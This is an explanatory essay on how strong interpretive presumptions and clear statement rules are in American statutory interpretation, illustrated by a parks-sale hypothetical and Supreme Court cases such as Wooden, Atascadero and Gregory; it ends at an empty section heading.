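# How Clear Must a Clear Statement Be? Degrees of Strength in Interpretive Presumptions

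## What it means for an interpretive presumption to be strong or weak

A canon is a general rule or presumption that judges use to interpret statutes. American judges use canons alongside dictionaries, the structure of the statute and, if they approve of it, legislative history (the statute's committee reports, floor debates and earlier drafts). Many canons are presumptions against a particular result. For instance, a court starts by assuming that Congress has not opened the states to lawsuits, and anyone who argues otherwise has to overcome that assumption.

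Interpretive presumptions vary widely in how much it takes to overcome them. MacPhee (2025), in *The Textualist Basis for Substantive Canons*, quotes a casebook that describes such presumptions as "maybe weak, maybe strong, maybe super-strong". These labels are useful shorthand, but a presumption can be strong in several respects, and a court can strengthen it in one without changing the others.

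### Linguistic and substantive canons

A linguistic canon describes how people use language and helps a reader find what a text says. In his 1995 lecture *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System*, Supreme Court Justice Scalia gave everyday examples. If a sign says children under 12 enter free, readers infer that a 13-year-old must pay. If someone mentions "tacks, staples, screws, nails, rivets, and other things", readers infer that the other things are fasteners. Scalia thought people objected to these inferences only because lawyers give them Latin names.

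A substantive canon favours or disfavours a result because of a value outside the statute, such as federalism or fairness to defendants. The best-known is the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute for the defendant. Eidelson and Stephenson (2023), in *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism*, offer a sharper test, under which a canon is substantive if it bears on a statute's legal effect other than as evidence of what a reasonable reader would take the lawmaker to have said. Their example is the canon against reading statutes to violate international law. One common defence of it is that Congress would not have wanted a violation if it had considered the matter. Even if that is true, it has no bearing on what Congress's words convey, so on this defence the canon counts as substantive.

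A linguistic canon deserves weight in proportion to its accuracy. The more consistently people write lists the way a canon describes, the better evidence it is of what a list in a statute means. A substantive canon has no natural weight of this kind, so someone, usually a court, has to decide how much federalism or fair warning should count against the apparent meaning of a statute.

Some canons are hard to classify as either substantive canons or ordinary evidence of meaning. Scalia suggested that ending a state's immunity from suit is so extraordinary that nobody would expect Congress to do it by implication. If so, a rule demanding an "unmistakably clear" statement is just normal reading. Barrett, then a law professor, was unconvinced. In *Substantive Canons and Faithful Agency* (2010), she pointed out that Scalia's suggestion came at the end of a long complaint about rules that favor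 particular outcomes, and that even people who make this argument tend to do so half-heartedly. Eidelson and Stephenson allow that the same canon can be substantive in one case and ordinary evidence of meaning in another, depending on the court's reasons for applying it.

### Why presume against a result the words could support?

A presumption against a result matters only where the words could support that result, so a court applying it will sometimes reject what the legislature meant. Courts and scholars give various reasons for accepting this. Lenity rests mostly on fair warning, since people ought to be able to find out what could send them to prison, though Barrett notes that others defend it as a way of leaving the creation of crimes to Congress. She also reports the law professor David Shapiro's view that all the canons reflect a preference for continuity, under which existing arrangements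 stay as they are until a legislature has faced the problem and chosen to change them.

Eskridge and Frickey (1992) discuss a more political reason in *Quasi-Constitutional Law*. Courts have difficulty enforcing some constitutional values, above all federalism, by striking down statutes, but they can still make legislators pay attention to those values by requiring clear text. Congress can still override the states, but it must do so openly. Eskridge and Frickey thought this was a good argument but rejected it, at least for the strongest rules, which they saw as an indirect way to practice the constitutional activism that most of the justices had publicly denounced.

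It is also not obvious that legislatures want courts to hesitate. The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook, whom Barrett quotes, argued in 1983 that a legislature probably thinks hard decisions in sensitive areas are exactly what courts are for. Eidelson and Stephenson raise a broader objection: whenever a substantive canon has any effect, the court reaches a result it would not have reached from the language alone. This objection seems weakest where the language gives no answer, but it is strong where the court sets aside the reading it considers best. Much of the argument about whether these presumptions are legitimate therefore depends on how strong they are.

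### Four settings

Suppose a city ordinance lets the parks director "manage and improve" the city's parks, and she sells one to a developer. A neighbour sues to undo the sale. The courts there presume that a power over public land does not include a power to sell it. This presumption counts against reading "manage and improve" to include selling, so that is the disfavoured reading. The presumption's strength depends on four factors.

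One measure of a presumption's strength is how early in the analysis it applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives lenity as an example of a canon that applies only after a court has used its other tools and found the statute ambiguous. A presumption that applies this late may never apply at all, and judges disagree about when to apply it. In *McNally v. United States* (1987), the majority applied lenity to a fraud statute that the dissenters found unambiguous. Other presumptions apply near the start because of the statute's subject matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Clear Statement Rules, Textualism, and the Administrative State* (2023) explains that such a rule can limit a statute that would otherwise be unambiguous. A judge might therefore have to rule against the party whose reading she thinks is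 better.

A presumption's threshold is how confident the reader must be in the disfavoured reading before adopting it. That may be slightly more likely than not, or close to certain. Courts express the threshold in adjectives such as "plain" and "unmistakably clear". Scalia asked how clear an unmistakably clear statement has to be, replied that there is no answer, and called such presumptions a thumb "of indeterminate weight" on the scales.

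Presumptions also differ in what evidence is admissible, meaning which sources the rule allows the reader to use. These might be the text alone, the text with its context, or legislative history as well. Suppose the council's parks committee wrote in its report that the director would be able to sell surplus land. Whether that report could decide the case or would be disregarded depends mostly on whether the rule admits it, and little on how convincing it is. In *Dellmuth v. Muth* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the stricter approach to abrogation, an act of Congress that removes the states' immunity from being sued, by refusing to consider legislative history as evidence of it.

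The remaining setting is specificity, which is how closely the words must name the thing in dispute. It is easy to confuse with the threshold. Suppose the ordinance let the director do anything with park land that a private owner could do. Private owners can sell, so there is no real doubt that she can too, and the clause would meet even a very high threshold. But the clause never mentions selling, so a court that requires words specifically about sale would find it insufficient.

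The threshold for overcoming a presumption and the evidence admissible to meet it can change separately, and they have. Healy (2001), in *Communis Opinio and the Methods of Statutory Interpretation*, traces the canon that courts should avoid readings that raise constitutional questions. In its traditional form, the canon broke ties in favour of the safer reading, so long as that reading was "fairly possible". In *NLRB v. Catholic Bishop of Chicago* (1979), a case about whether the federal labour board had jurisdiction over lay teachers in church schools, the Supreme Court raised the threshold by asking for a "clear expression" of what Congress intended, but it was still willing to look for that expression in legislative history. The admissible evidence narrowed only later. Healy's example is *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), where the Court required that the disfavoured reading be plain to anyone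 reading the statute. Healy objects that a demand for clear text goes beyond the purpose of *Catholic Bishop*, which was to make sure that Congress had deliberated. The objection is fair, since legislators can deliberate in a committee report.

The certainty a presumption requires and the sources it lets judges consult can vary separately, so sometimes neither of two presumptions is stronger than the other. Suppose judges in one city may look only at the text of an ordinance but need only be fairly sure of its meaning, while judges in the next city may consult any source but must be nearly certain. If the text contains nothing about sales but every councillor signed a report stating that the director could sell, the sale fails in the first city and probably stands in the second. If instead a clause moderately favours a power of sale and there is no report, the results swap.

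### Four rungs and one park

Still, courts often strengthen a presumption in several of these ways at once, so a scale of four levels is a useful simplification, though an incomplete one. The result for the sale of the park differs at each level.

The weakest presumption is a tiebreaker, which decides only when all other evidence leaves the readings evenly balanced or hopelessly unclear. Many judges would undo the sale without any presumption, because they would think that managing a park means looking after it. But suppose the judge is torn, because people who manage investments sell them all the time and the price of one park might pay for improvements to six others. If the judge has only the words "manage and improve" to go on, the presumption applies and the director loses. Almost any further evidence in her favour would change the result. A preamble about making better use of surplus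 land might be enough, because the presumption no longer applies once the judge leans even slightly towards a power of sale.

A rebuttable presumption is a starting assumption that ordinary evidence of meaning, including context, can overcome. Because it applies from the start, the director needs more than evidence slightly in her favor, and the preamble alone probably isn't enough. The committee report probably would be, particularly if the minutes also showed that the council voted down an amendment to forbid sales. Eskridge and Frickey's version of this presumption allows evidence from text, legislative history and purpose, so she can combine all three.

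Under a clear statement rule, a court will not adopt the disfavoured reading unless the statute clearly requires it. In Eskridge and Frickey's form of the rule, the clear statement must be on the face of the statute, so the director cannot rely on the report or the minutes, however convincing they are, and needs support from the ordinance itself. Suppose another section requires her to pay the price of any park she sells into a maintenance fund. That section does not grant a power to sell, but it would be pointless if she had none, so the power follows by necessary implication. A necessary implication is a meaning that the text does not state but that must follow from what it does state. A court that accepts such implications could uphold the sale. A looser section about "proceeds from sales of park land" would not be enough, since the council might be the seller.

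The strongest presumption is the super-strong clear statement rule, Eskridge and Frickey's name for a clear statement rule that only unmistakably clear statutory text can satisfy. In its strictest form, nothing short of express text is enough. The maintenance-fund section fails because it presupposes that the director can sell park land but does not give her that power, and the clause giving her the powers of a private owner fails because it is general. Sworn statements from every council member that they had meant her to be able to sell would make no difference. She needs a provision that the director may sell park land, or other words that are just as direct. The court still need not insist on magic words, a particular form of words without which a rule could not be satisfied; "transfer ownership of park land for a price" is about as express as "sell".

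### Why the label does not settle the matter

Courts and commentators do not use these terms consistently. Eskridge and Frickey reserve "presumption" for canons that yield to ordinary evidence, whereas the Congressional Research Service uses it for canons in general, including clear statement rules. Lenity is usually considered a tiebreaker, but Barrett notes that judges sometimes describe it as a rule of narrow construction, which lets them choose a less plausible reading that makes less conduct criminal. She also argues that the canons on avoiding constitutional questions and violations of international law work just as clear statement rules do, although courts don't call them that.

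Healy found the same looseness in *communis opinio*, an old canon that gives weight to the settled common understanding of a statute. Courts have used it to break ties, to set a presumptive meaning and to override fairly plain text, whether or not they said which. He writes that open argument about a canon's strength is relatively rare. One exception is *Hagen v. Utah* (1994), which involved the canon against reading statutes to shrink Indian reservations. The Supreme Court treated that canon as a tiebreaker and rejected the argument that it required a clear statement.

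Courts still face this problem with the major questions doctrine, which requires a federal agency to point to clear authorization from Congress before it regulates on a matter of great economic and political significance. Justice Gorsuch calls the doctrine a clear statement rule that protects the separation of powers. Justice Barrett treats it as part of the context any sensible person would consider when reading a grant of power, which makes it much more like a linguistic canon. The Court did not settle the question in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a presidential power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the majority split over whether to base that conclusion on the doctrine or on ordinary tools of interpretation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counted four opinions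 that embraced the doctrine, each in its own way.

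## Tiebreakers and rebuttable presumptions

The weakest presumptions are tiebreakers. *On Law's Tiebreakers* (Samaha 2010) gives penalty shootouts in soccer as an everyday example and defines a tiebreaker strictly, as a "lexically inferior" decision rule. The term refers to the way dictionaries order words, where second letters matter only when the first letters are the same. "Azure" comes before "baby" even though its second letter is the last in the alphabet.

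In the same way, a judge turns to a tiebreaker only if the main evidence of a statute's meaning yields no answer. Samaha's later article *If the Text Is Clear* (2018) distinguishes this from simply considering sources in order. A judge might read the text first and the committee reports second and then weigh them together, in which case the reports count every time, whereas reports used only as a tiebreaker count only in some cases.

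Samaha found that more than forty state supreme courts consider legislative history only if the text is unclear, and about thirty-five treat government agencies' views the same way. He describes this as a compromise between judges who would always weigh such sources and judges who would never look at them, and he isn't sure it is a good one. The practice saves effort and probably makes a definite answer more likely, but it sometimes excludes useful information.

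It also requires judges to ignore things they have already read. Lawyers put all their arguments in the same brief, so Raymond Randolph, a federal appeals judge, asked in 1994 how anyone could say that a judge had turned to legislative history only after finding the text ambiguous. Samaha tested this by giving invented cases to about a hundred appellate judges. In a trade name dispute, he found little sign that legislative history had improperly influenced them. In an election law case, an agency's position did influence judges who should have set it aside. Judges who are told to save something for last may therefore let it affect their decisions too early.

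### Lenity and the ten storage units

The rule of lenity is the standard legal example of a tiebreaker. In a 2023 opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Professor Barrett Offers A "Theory For Rationalizing" The Major Questions Doctrine*, Justice Barrett gave lenity, unlike the canons she calls strong-form, "the modest role of breaking a tie between equally plausible interpretations".

*United States v. Santos* (2008), an example in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025), came close to a real tie. A money-laundering statute prohibited certain uses of the "proceeds" of crime, a word that could mean everything a criminal business took in or only its profits. Four justices thought the statute favoured neither meaning, so they chose profits, which is always the better reading for the defendant. The government then had to ask Congress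 for a clearer law, and in 2009 Congress defined proceeds to include gross receipts.

Most cases are less evenly balanced, and Supreme Court justices disagree about how much doubt lenity requires, as they did in *Wooden v. United States* (2022). In 1997 William Dale Wooden and three other men broke into a storage building in Georgia and went through the interior walls from unit to unit, stealing from ten of them. He pleaded guilty to ten counts of burglary. In 2014 a police officer visiting his house saw guns, which Wooden, as a felon, could not lawfully possess. Federal law sets a fifteen-year minimum sentence for that offence if the offender has three earlier convictions for certain felonies committed "on occasions different from one another". Before prosecutors invoked this provision, the probation office had recommended 21 to 27 months. The trial court counted each storage unit as a separate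 occasion and sentenced him to 188 months.

All nine justices thought this was wrong. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, relied on ordinary usage, in which nobody would say that Wooden had burgled the building on ten occasions. She listed factors for future cases, such as timing, location and how closely the crimes were related, but did not discuss lenity.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought lenity was the better reason for it. He doubted that the ordinary meaning was as obvious as the majority claimed, because each burglary involved a different person's property and another wall to break through, and every lower-court judge in the case had found separate occasions. In his view, courts should rule for the defendant whenever there is reasonable doubt about how a penal law applies. Justice Sotomayor joined his discussion of lenity.

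Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority and wrote separately to answer Gorsuch. He would apply lenity only if a statute is still "grievously ambiguous", not just hard to interpret, after a court has used every other tool. He reasoned that judges who use all those tools nearly always find a best reading, so lenity should "rarely if ever" make a difference. He quoted the law professor Dan Kahan's remark that if lenity always comes last, "it should essentially come in never".

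Gorsuch's historical argument is stronger. In *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), prosecutors charged a sailor with a killing on a river in China under a statute that covered manslaughter on the "high seas". Chief Justice Marshall accepted that other parts of the law might suggest Congress had wanted to cover such a case, but still refused to extend the statute's words to it. By 1850 the Court was giving defendants the benefit of "all reasonable doubts" about a penal statute. Gorsuch traced the word "grievous" to *Huddleston v. United States* (1974), where it did not affect the result because the Court found the statute unambiguous. Kavanaugh did not dispute this history but relied on more recent practice, citing four decisions from 2014 to 2016 that used the word, though Gorsuch has a longer list of modern decisions supporting him.

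Both justices want people to have fair notice of what is criminal. Kavanaugh would protect it mainly through the presumption of mens rea, which requires the government to prove a guilty state of mind for each element of a crime unless Congress plainly provides otherwise. That presumption would not have helped Wooden, who knew he was breaking into storage units, because the doubt was about how to count the break-ins. Kavanaugh also worried that a looser trigger for lenity would lead to inconsistent decisions, because ambiguity is "in the eye of the beholder". But judges can also disagree about whether an ambiguity is grievous, so a stricter trigger mainly means that lenity, and the inconsistency that goes with it, affects fewer results.

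### How wide is a tie?

Suppose a judge decides a hundred difficult cases about criminal statutes. After using every other interpretive tool, she leans towards the defendant in fifty-five and towards the government in forty-two, and she cannot choose in three. In thirty of the forty-two, she admits that a sensible colleague could disagree with her. If lenity requires an exact tie, it decides only the three cases. If reasonable doubt is enough, it also decides the thirty, and in those she has to rule against the reading she thinks is better.

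Lenity is no longer a tiebreaker in those thirty cases, because the competing readings are not tied. Some of the older decisions Gorsuch cites went further; one from 1890 required that the defendant's conduct fall "plainly and unmistakably" within the statute. That is close to a clear statement rule. Shadgett (2022), a survey of proposals for reforming lenity, calls the version associated with Justice Scalia and the lawyer Shon Hopwood "clear statement lenity."

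Gorsuch found reasonable doubt in *Wooden* partly because reasonable people had disagreed about the answer. The Supreme Court often takes criminal cases because the appeals courts disagree, as it did in *Wooden*, so by this reasoning defendants would win many cases as soon as the Court agreed to hear them. Gorsuch presumably doesn't want that, since he accepts that judges sometimes find ambiguity too quickly. Judges therefore need a way to distinguish reasonable doubt from ordinary disagreement, but Gorsuch offers little guidance in his opinion.

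The two justices also disagree about what a judge should do before turning to lenity. Kavanaugh wants her to exhaust the other interpretive tools first. Gorsuch would have her go directly from an unclear text to lenity, without using legislative history or unstated purposes to justify a harsher sentence. He gives the example of a man who sells drugs to the same undercover officer twice, an hour apart, on the same street corner. Under the majority's approach, a judge would weigh the shared location against the gap in time, and if that didn't settle the question, she could consider the statute's history and purpose. She would probably reach an answer this way and so not apply lenity. Gorsuch would count the two sales as one occasion if the text left a reasonable doubt.

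As of late 2025, the Supreme Court had not chosen between the two standards. Harawa's *Reviving lenity* reported in December 2025 that every federal appeals court had used both. The Court has also continued to read criminal statutes narrowly on other grounds. For example, in *Dubin v. United States* (2023), it held that a man who used a patient's identification number to overbill Medicaid had not committed aggravated identity theft. The Congressional Research Service attributes that result to the statute's text and structure and to concern about fair notice, without mentioning lenity.

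Decisions like this fit Kavanaugh's prediction that the other tools will nearly always produce an answer. Defendants may also be getting some of lenity's protection without courts calling it lenity. Johnson (2025), in *Major-Questions Lenity*, argues that several recent narrow readings use reasoning much like that of the major questions doctrine, and that this amounts to a modest form of lenity.

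### Contracts and their drafters

Under a similar rule in contract law, contra proferentem, a court reads an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. An insurer that writes a confusing exclusion into a policy, for example, may have to pay the claim. The rule encourages companies to write clearly, and it usually helps people who had no chance to change the wording.

The Supreme Court treated this rule as a last resort in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). A hacker had tricked an employee of Lamps Plus, a lighting retailer, into disclosing the tax information of about 1,300 workers. One of them, Frank Varela, sued on behalf of the group. His employment contract required him to arbitrate disputes. A federal appeals court found the contract ambiguous about whether workers could arbitrate as a class and, applying California law, read it against the company.

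The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts called contra proferentem a last resort, to be used when the ordinary methods have failed to reveal what the parties meant. A court that reaches that point is choosing a result for policy reasons, so applying the rule cannot establish that the company agreed to anything. Federal arbitration law makes class arbitration depend on the parties' consent, and the majority held that an ambiguous contract did not establish consent. Justice Kagan, dissenting, saw contra proferentem as a neutral rule that states apply to every kind of contract, and thought federal law left it in place.

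Varela therefore lost even though the contract was ambiguous and his employer had written it. The majority in effect started with a presumption against class arbitration, so ambiguity favoured the company before the rule of reading ambiguity against the drafter could apply.

### Presumptions that apply from the start

A rebuttable presumption, unlike a tiebreaker, carries weight from the beginning. In a 2024 case about veterans' education benefits, Kavanaugh's examples of substantive canons included the presumptions against applying statutes retroactively and against applying them abroad, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh Rejects The Substantive "Veterans Benefits" Canon*. He said such canons can lead a court away from the best reading, a point similar to Eidelson and Stephenson's. That concern does not apply to tiebreakers, which matter only when there is no best reading.

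Presumptions of this kind can protect criminal defendants without relying on lenity. In *Barrett v. United States*, decided in January 2026, the Supreme Court rejected separate convictions arising from a fatal robbery. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Reject Separate Convictions in Fatal Robbery Case* reports that the Court required Congress to show clearly that it wanted to authorize both convictions, and found that it had not. The defendant therefore did not need to persuade the justices that the arguments were evenly balanced.

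One of the best-known rebuttable presumptions is that people harmed by a federal agency's decision can ask a court to review it. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court said that only "clear and convincing evidence" that Congress intended otherwise would overcome this presumption. In trials, that phrase means a demanding standard of proof, so taken literally it would have made the presumption very hard to defeat.

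*Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984) softened the phrase. Consumers objected to federal orders setting minimum milk prices, which they said made a cheaper product based on milk powder uneconomic. The statute let milk handlers, the businesses that buy milk from farmers, challenge an order in court only after complaining to the Secretary of Agriculture. It neither authorized nor prohibited lawsuits by consumers. The Court inferred that Congress had not meant to let consumers sue, because a handler could otherwise avoid the complaint procedure by finding a consumer to bring the case.

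The Court explained that it had never applied "clear and convincing evidence" in the strict sense used at trials. Congress's intention only had to be "fairly discernible" in the statutory scheme. Judges could find it in specific language, legislative history, earlier court decisions that Congress had accepted, or the design of the statute as a whole. But the presumption still allowed the lawsuit to go ahead if there was substantial doubt about what Congress wanted. Consumers would therefore have won some cases in which a judge leaned slightly towards the government, which they could not do with a tiebreaker.

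Later opinions departed from the softer wording. In *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians* (1986), two years after *Block*, the Court called the presumption "strong" and said the government had a "heavy burden". It repeated both phrases in *Mach Mining v. EEOC* (2015), while accepting that a statute's language or structure could meet the burden. In *Cuozzo Speed Technologies v. Lee* (2016), a patent case, the Court asked for "clear and convincing" indications but allowed judges to find them in the kinds of evidence listed in *Block*, and it held that the presumption had been overcome. The Court returned to the full phrase "clear and convincing evidence" in *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), an immigration case.

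Two years later, in *Patel v. Garland* (2022), the Court this time seemed to treat the presumption as a tiebreaker. The majority found an immigration statute clear and said it therefore had no reason to resort to the presumption. Because the adjectives the Court uses to describe the presumption's strength vary from year to year, the evidence that has defeated it is a better guide. In *Block*, an inference from the design of the statute was enough to defeat it.

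The justices argued about a similar question in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), which concerned the presumption against applying American law abroad. Australian investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued in New York under American securities law, because the misleading figures had come from a subsidiary in Florida. Justice Scalia's majority opinion rejected the claim, finding no clear indication that the statute covered share purchases abroad. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but accused the majority of turning a flexible presumption into a clear statement rule. He thought the presumption could serve as a background norm or a tiebreaker, but judges still had to give the statute its most faithful reading. Scalia replied that he was not asking for a provision stating that the law applied abroad, and that context "can be consulted as well". Judges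 could therefore consider more than the statute's express terms, but they still needed a clear indication. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court confirmed that an express statement was unnecessary. It applied a racketeering statute to some foreign conduct because the statute incorporated other crimes that plainly covered conduct abroad.

### Order and weight

A tiebreaker and a rebuttable presumption can lead to different results only when the other evidence slightly favours the disfavoured reading, because only the rebuttable presumption can still change the result. Both lead to the same result in an exact tie, so a case like *Santos* cannot show which one a court is using. A case with overwhelming evidence for the disfavoured reading cannot show this either, because neither would change the result.

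The order of topics in a judicial opinion is not a reliable guide either. Samaha mentions a 2017 case in which California's highest court called a statute clear, said it needed to go no further, and then checked the legislative history anyway. Likewise, a judge may give a presumption weight throughout her reasoning but mention it only in the final paragraph, or mention it on the first page and never need it.

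A presumption that judges apply late usually has little weight, but it can have more. Gorsuch's version of lenity, like a tiebreaker, applies only after the traditional tools have failed to give a clear answer. It has more weight than a tiebreaker, though, because a judge who thinks the drug dealer's two sales were probably separate occasions, and has a reasonable doubt, must still count them as one.

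## Clear statement rules and the super-strong version

A judge applying a rebuttable presumption still tries to work out what the statute means, but gives extra weight to one reading. Nagle (1995), in *Waiving Sovereign Immunity in an Age of Clear Statement Rules*, points out that courts usually ask what a statute means, but under clear statement rules they ask only whether it means one particular thing. If the statute doesn't clearly have that meaning, the side relying on it loses, even if that reading is probably right.

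### How a court applies the rule

*Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) is a fairly simple example. Congress had offered states money to care for people with developmental disabilities. The statute's bill of rights gave those people a "right" to "appropriate treatment" in the "least restrictive" environment. The Supreme Court had to decide whether they could enforce that right against a state that had taken the money.

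The court first identifies the value the rule protects. Justice Rehnquist compared a federal grant to a contract, in which a state accepts conditions in return for money. A state can't knowingly accept conditions it has no way of discovering.

Next, the court asks whether the disfavoured reading affects that value. In *Pennhurst* it plainly did, because an enforceable right to appropriate treatment would have placed large and rather indefinite obligations on every state in the programme.

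The court then asks whether the statute clearly requires the disfavoured reading. Rehnquist asked whether a state could have made an informed choice to take on these obligations, and he concluded that it could not, even though the word "right" suggests something enforceable.

Finally, the court adopts another tenable reading. The majority held that the bill of rights created no enforceable rights against the states. A judge can reach this result even if she finds the other side's reading more natural, because the alternative only has to be tenable. If the words leave no tenable alternative, Congress has satisfied the rule and the court adopts the disfavoured reading.

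### Eskridge and Frickey's three rungs

Eskridge and Frickey introduced the term "super-strong clear statement rule" in their 1992 article while testing a theory about canons in general. In 1950 the law professor Karl Llewellyn had argued that canons cannot predict decisions because every canon has another that opposes it. Eskridge and Frickey agreed that canons don't force judges to reach particular results, but they thought judges' choice of substantive canons showed which values those judges cared about. If so, the Court's canons should change when its values change.

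In "Quasi-Constitutional Law" (1992), William Eskridge and Philip Frickey compared the Supreme Court's constitutionally based canons in its 1975 to 1980 terms with those of the following decade. They sorted the canons into presumptions, clear statement rules and super-strong clear statement rules. The super-strong rules required statutory text that addressed the specific problem.

The change was easiest to see in the cases on state immunity. In 1973 the Court still looked to legislative history. It refused to let some state employees sue their state under a wage and hour law that Congress had extended to them, partly because nothing in that history suggested that Congress thought it was removing the state's immunity. By 1985 the Court wanted unmistakable language in the statute itself.

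The Court also strengthened the presumption against applying American law abroad. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), it held that the federal ban on job discrimination did not protect Americans working overseas for American companies. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the majority had turned the presumption into a clear statement rule. Such rules, he wrote, "shield important values from an insufficiently strong legislative intent to displace them". Under such a rule, a court may accept that Congress probably wanted a result and still refuse to give effect to it.

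Eskridge and Frickey's evidence is thinner for the rule protecting the President's power over foreign affairs. Their main example is *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986). Congress had told the executive branch to certify foreign fishing that would "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme. Japanese whalers regularly exceeded the programme's limits, but the Court held that this did not clearly diminish its effectiveness. Eskridge and Frickey considered this reading strained and inferred a super-strong rule from it. The Court did not announce such a rule, and its deference to the executive branch's interpretation could explain the result without one.

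Eskridge and Frickey's *Foreword* (1994) includes a long table of the canons the Court was then using. The table below compares some of the 1994 labels with the history in their 1992 article.

| What the canon protects | Late 1970s | By 1991 | Label in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States' immunity from suit | Presumption | Super-strong rule | Super-strong rule |
| Core state functions | Constitutional limit on Congress | Super-strong rule | Super-strong rule |
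| The President's power over foreign affairs | Clear statement rule | Super-strong rule | Super-strong rule |
| States that accept federal grants | No specific rule | Clear statement rule | Rule |
| The territorial limits of American law | Presumption | Clear statement rule | Rule |
| Court review of agency decisions | Presumption | Presumption | Presumption |

The 1994 table labels two more substantive canons super-strong. One protects the federal government's immunity from suit, and the other disfavors reading a statute to convey federal land to private parties. The second is a federal canon similar to the presumption in the parks example.

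The labeling is less consistent than the three definitions suggest. Some entries, such as the instruction to read statutory exemptions narrowly, have no label. Lenity appears as a "rule", although its entry makes it depend on ambiguity.

Parts of the classification are also out of date. Eskridge and Frickey doubted a few entries when they published it, including the presumption that private parties can enforce important federal rights. The Court has since relaxed the rule on applying American law abroad by letting judges consult context, as *Morrison* and *RJR Nabisco* show. Their 1992 article also described a clear statement rule requiring courts to defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, but the Court abandoned that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

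The clear statement rule on state immunity now matters in fewer cases, because the Court held in *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996) that Congress cannot remove that immunity under its power to regulate commerce, however clearly it writes. Eskridge and Frickey had warned in 1992 that new appointments to the Court might lead to this.

### "Any recipient of Federal assistance"

The leading decision on state immunity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Atascadero State Hospital v. Scanlon* (1985). Douglas Scanlon, who had diabetes and no sight in one eye, applied to a California state hospital in 1978 for a job as a graduate student assistant recreational therapist. He sued in federal court, alleging that the hospital rejected him solely because of his disabilities.

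The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibited discrimination against disabled people in "any program or activity receiving Federal financial assistance". In 1978 Congress added remedies for anyone harmed by "any recipient of Federal assistance". California received federal assistance and did not deny it, so Scanlon argued that people could sue the state like any other recipient.

He lost five to four. Justice Powell wrote that Congress could remove the states' immunity only by making its intention "unmistakably clear in the language of the statute". A general authorization to sue was not enough, because the states' constitutional role made them unlike other recipients of federal money. Powell added that courts should be especially careful because they were deciding the extent of their own power.

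The majority treated California's constitution the same way. The constitution allowed suits against the state "in such courts as shall be directed by law", but Powell held that this did not waive immunity in federal court, because a waiver had to specify federal court. He also held that California had not consented to be sued merely by taking federal funds.

Justice Brennan's dissent makes it hard to believe that Congress had overlooked the states. The states received more than $31 billion from the federal government in 1972–73, while Congress was considering the Act. Federal regulations defined recipients to include states, and a Senate committee had approved those regulations before Congress added the remedies. One senator explained how a winning plaintiff could collect attorney's fees from a state.

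Brennan also traced how the test had tightened. In 1973 the Court had asked for a clear intention. A year later it asked for express language or an implication so overwhelming that it left no other reasonable reading. By 1984 it wanted an "unequivocal expression" of intent, and in *Atascadero* it required that expression to be in the statute itself. The 1974 version would have accepted a necessary implication from the text, and Scanlon had a good argument that there was one. Brennan thought the new drafting rules were meant to keep disfavoured lawsuits out of federal court and had little to do with finding out what Congress wanted.

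Scanlon's difficulty was specificity, even though Powell justified the rule by the need to be certain of what Congress intended, which sounds like a matter of threshold. "Any recipient" certainly includes California, but Scanlon needed words directed at states, and more evidence of the same general kind would not have helped him. The parks director has the same problem when she relies on a clause giving her all the powers of a private owner.

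### Judges who are not quite employees

In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a statute that did mention states. Missouri's constitution required most state judges to retire at 70. Ellis Gregory and Anthony Nugent, judges appointed by the governor, argued that this violated the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Congress had extended the Act to states as employers in 1974, but it had excluded elected officials, their personal staff, their immediate advisers and any "appointee on the policymaking level".

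The two judges argued that they decided cases and did not make policy. They also relied on the canon that a word takes its meaning from its neighbours. The exclusions for personal staff and immediate advisers covered people who worked closely with elected officials, so the judges argued that the exclusion for policymaking appointees should be read the same way. Missouri's governor, John Ashcroft, replied that judges make policy whenever they develop the common law, which consists of earlier decisions and has no authoritative text.

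Justice O'Connor admitted that "appointee on the policymaking level" would be an odd way for Congress to exclude judges. This would have helped Gregory and Nugent if she had been looking for the best reading. But she required a clear statement that the Act included judges, not that it excluded them, because choosing the qualifications of its judges is among the most fundamental decisions a state makes. It was at least ambiguous whether the exclusion covered judges, so the Act did not apply and the judges had to retire.

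O'Connor also said that Congress did not have to mention judges by name. The Act plainly covers every state employee outside the exclusions. A typist in a state office is not elected, does not advise the governor and has no policymaking role, so the Act protects her even though it does not mention typists. Without the policymaking exclusion, the Act could presumably have protected appointed judges in the same way.

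Treating the rules in *Atascadero* and *Gregory* as equally strong is a little misleading. Eskridge and Frickey called the *Gregory* rule super-strong partly because O'Connor said the Court had to be "absolutely certain" of what Congress intended. But *Gregory* required less specificity than *Atascadero*, since general words could satisfy the rule if they left no real doubt. In *Atascadero*, general words failed even though California was obviously a recipient of federal assistance.

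One way to reconcile the two decisions is by whether each statute named the states. The age discrimination law defined "employer" to include a state, so Congress had clearly decided to regulate states, and only the treatment of judges was in doubt. The Rehabilitation Act's remedies did not single out states. A court could sensibly require Congress to name the states and then accept general language about the details.

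In *Gregory*, Justice White, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that Missouri could make its judges retire but objected to the plain statement rule. Congress had clearly outlawed age discrimination by states, White wrote, so the only remaining question was the ordinary one of what "employee" meant. Seven justices therefore agreed on the result, but only five supported the rule. They disagreed about whether Congress, once it has clearly entered a protected area, must be equally clear about every part of that area it wants to cover.

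### Objections to the strongest rules

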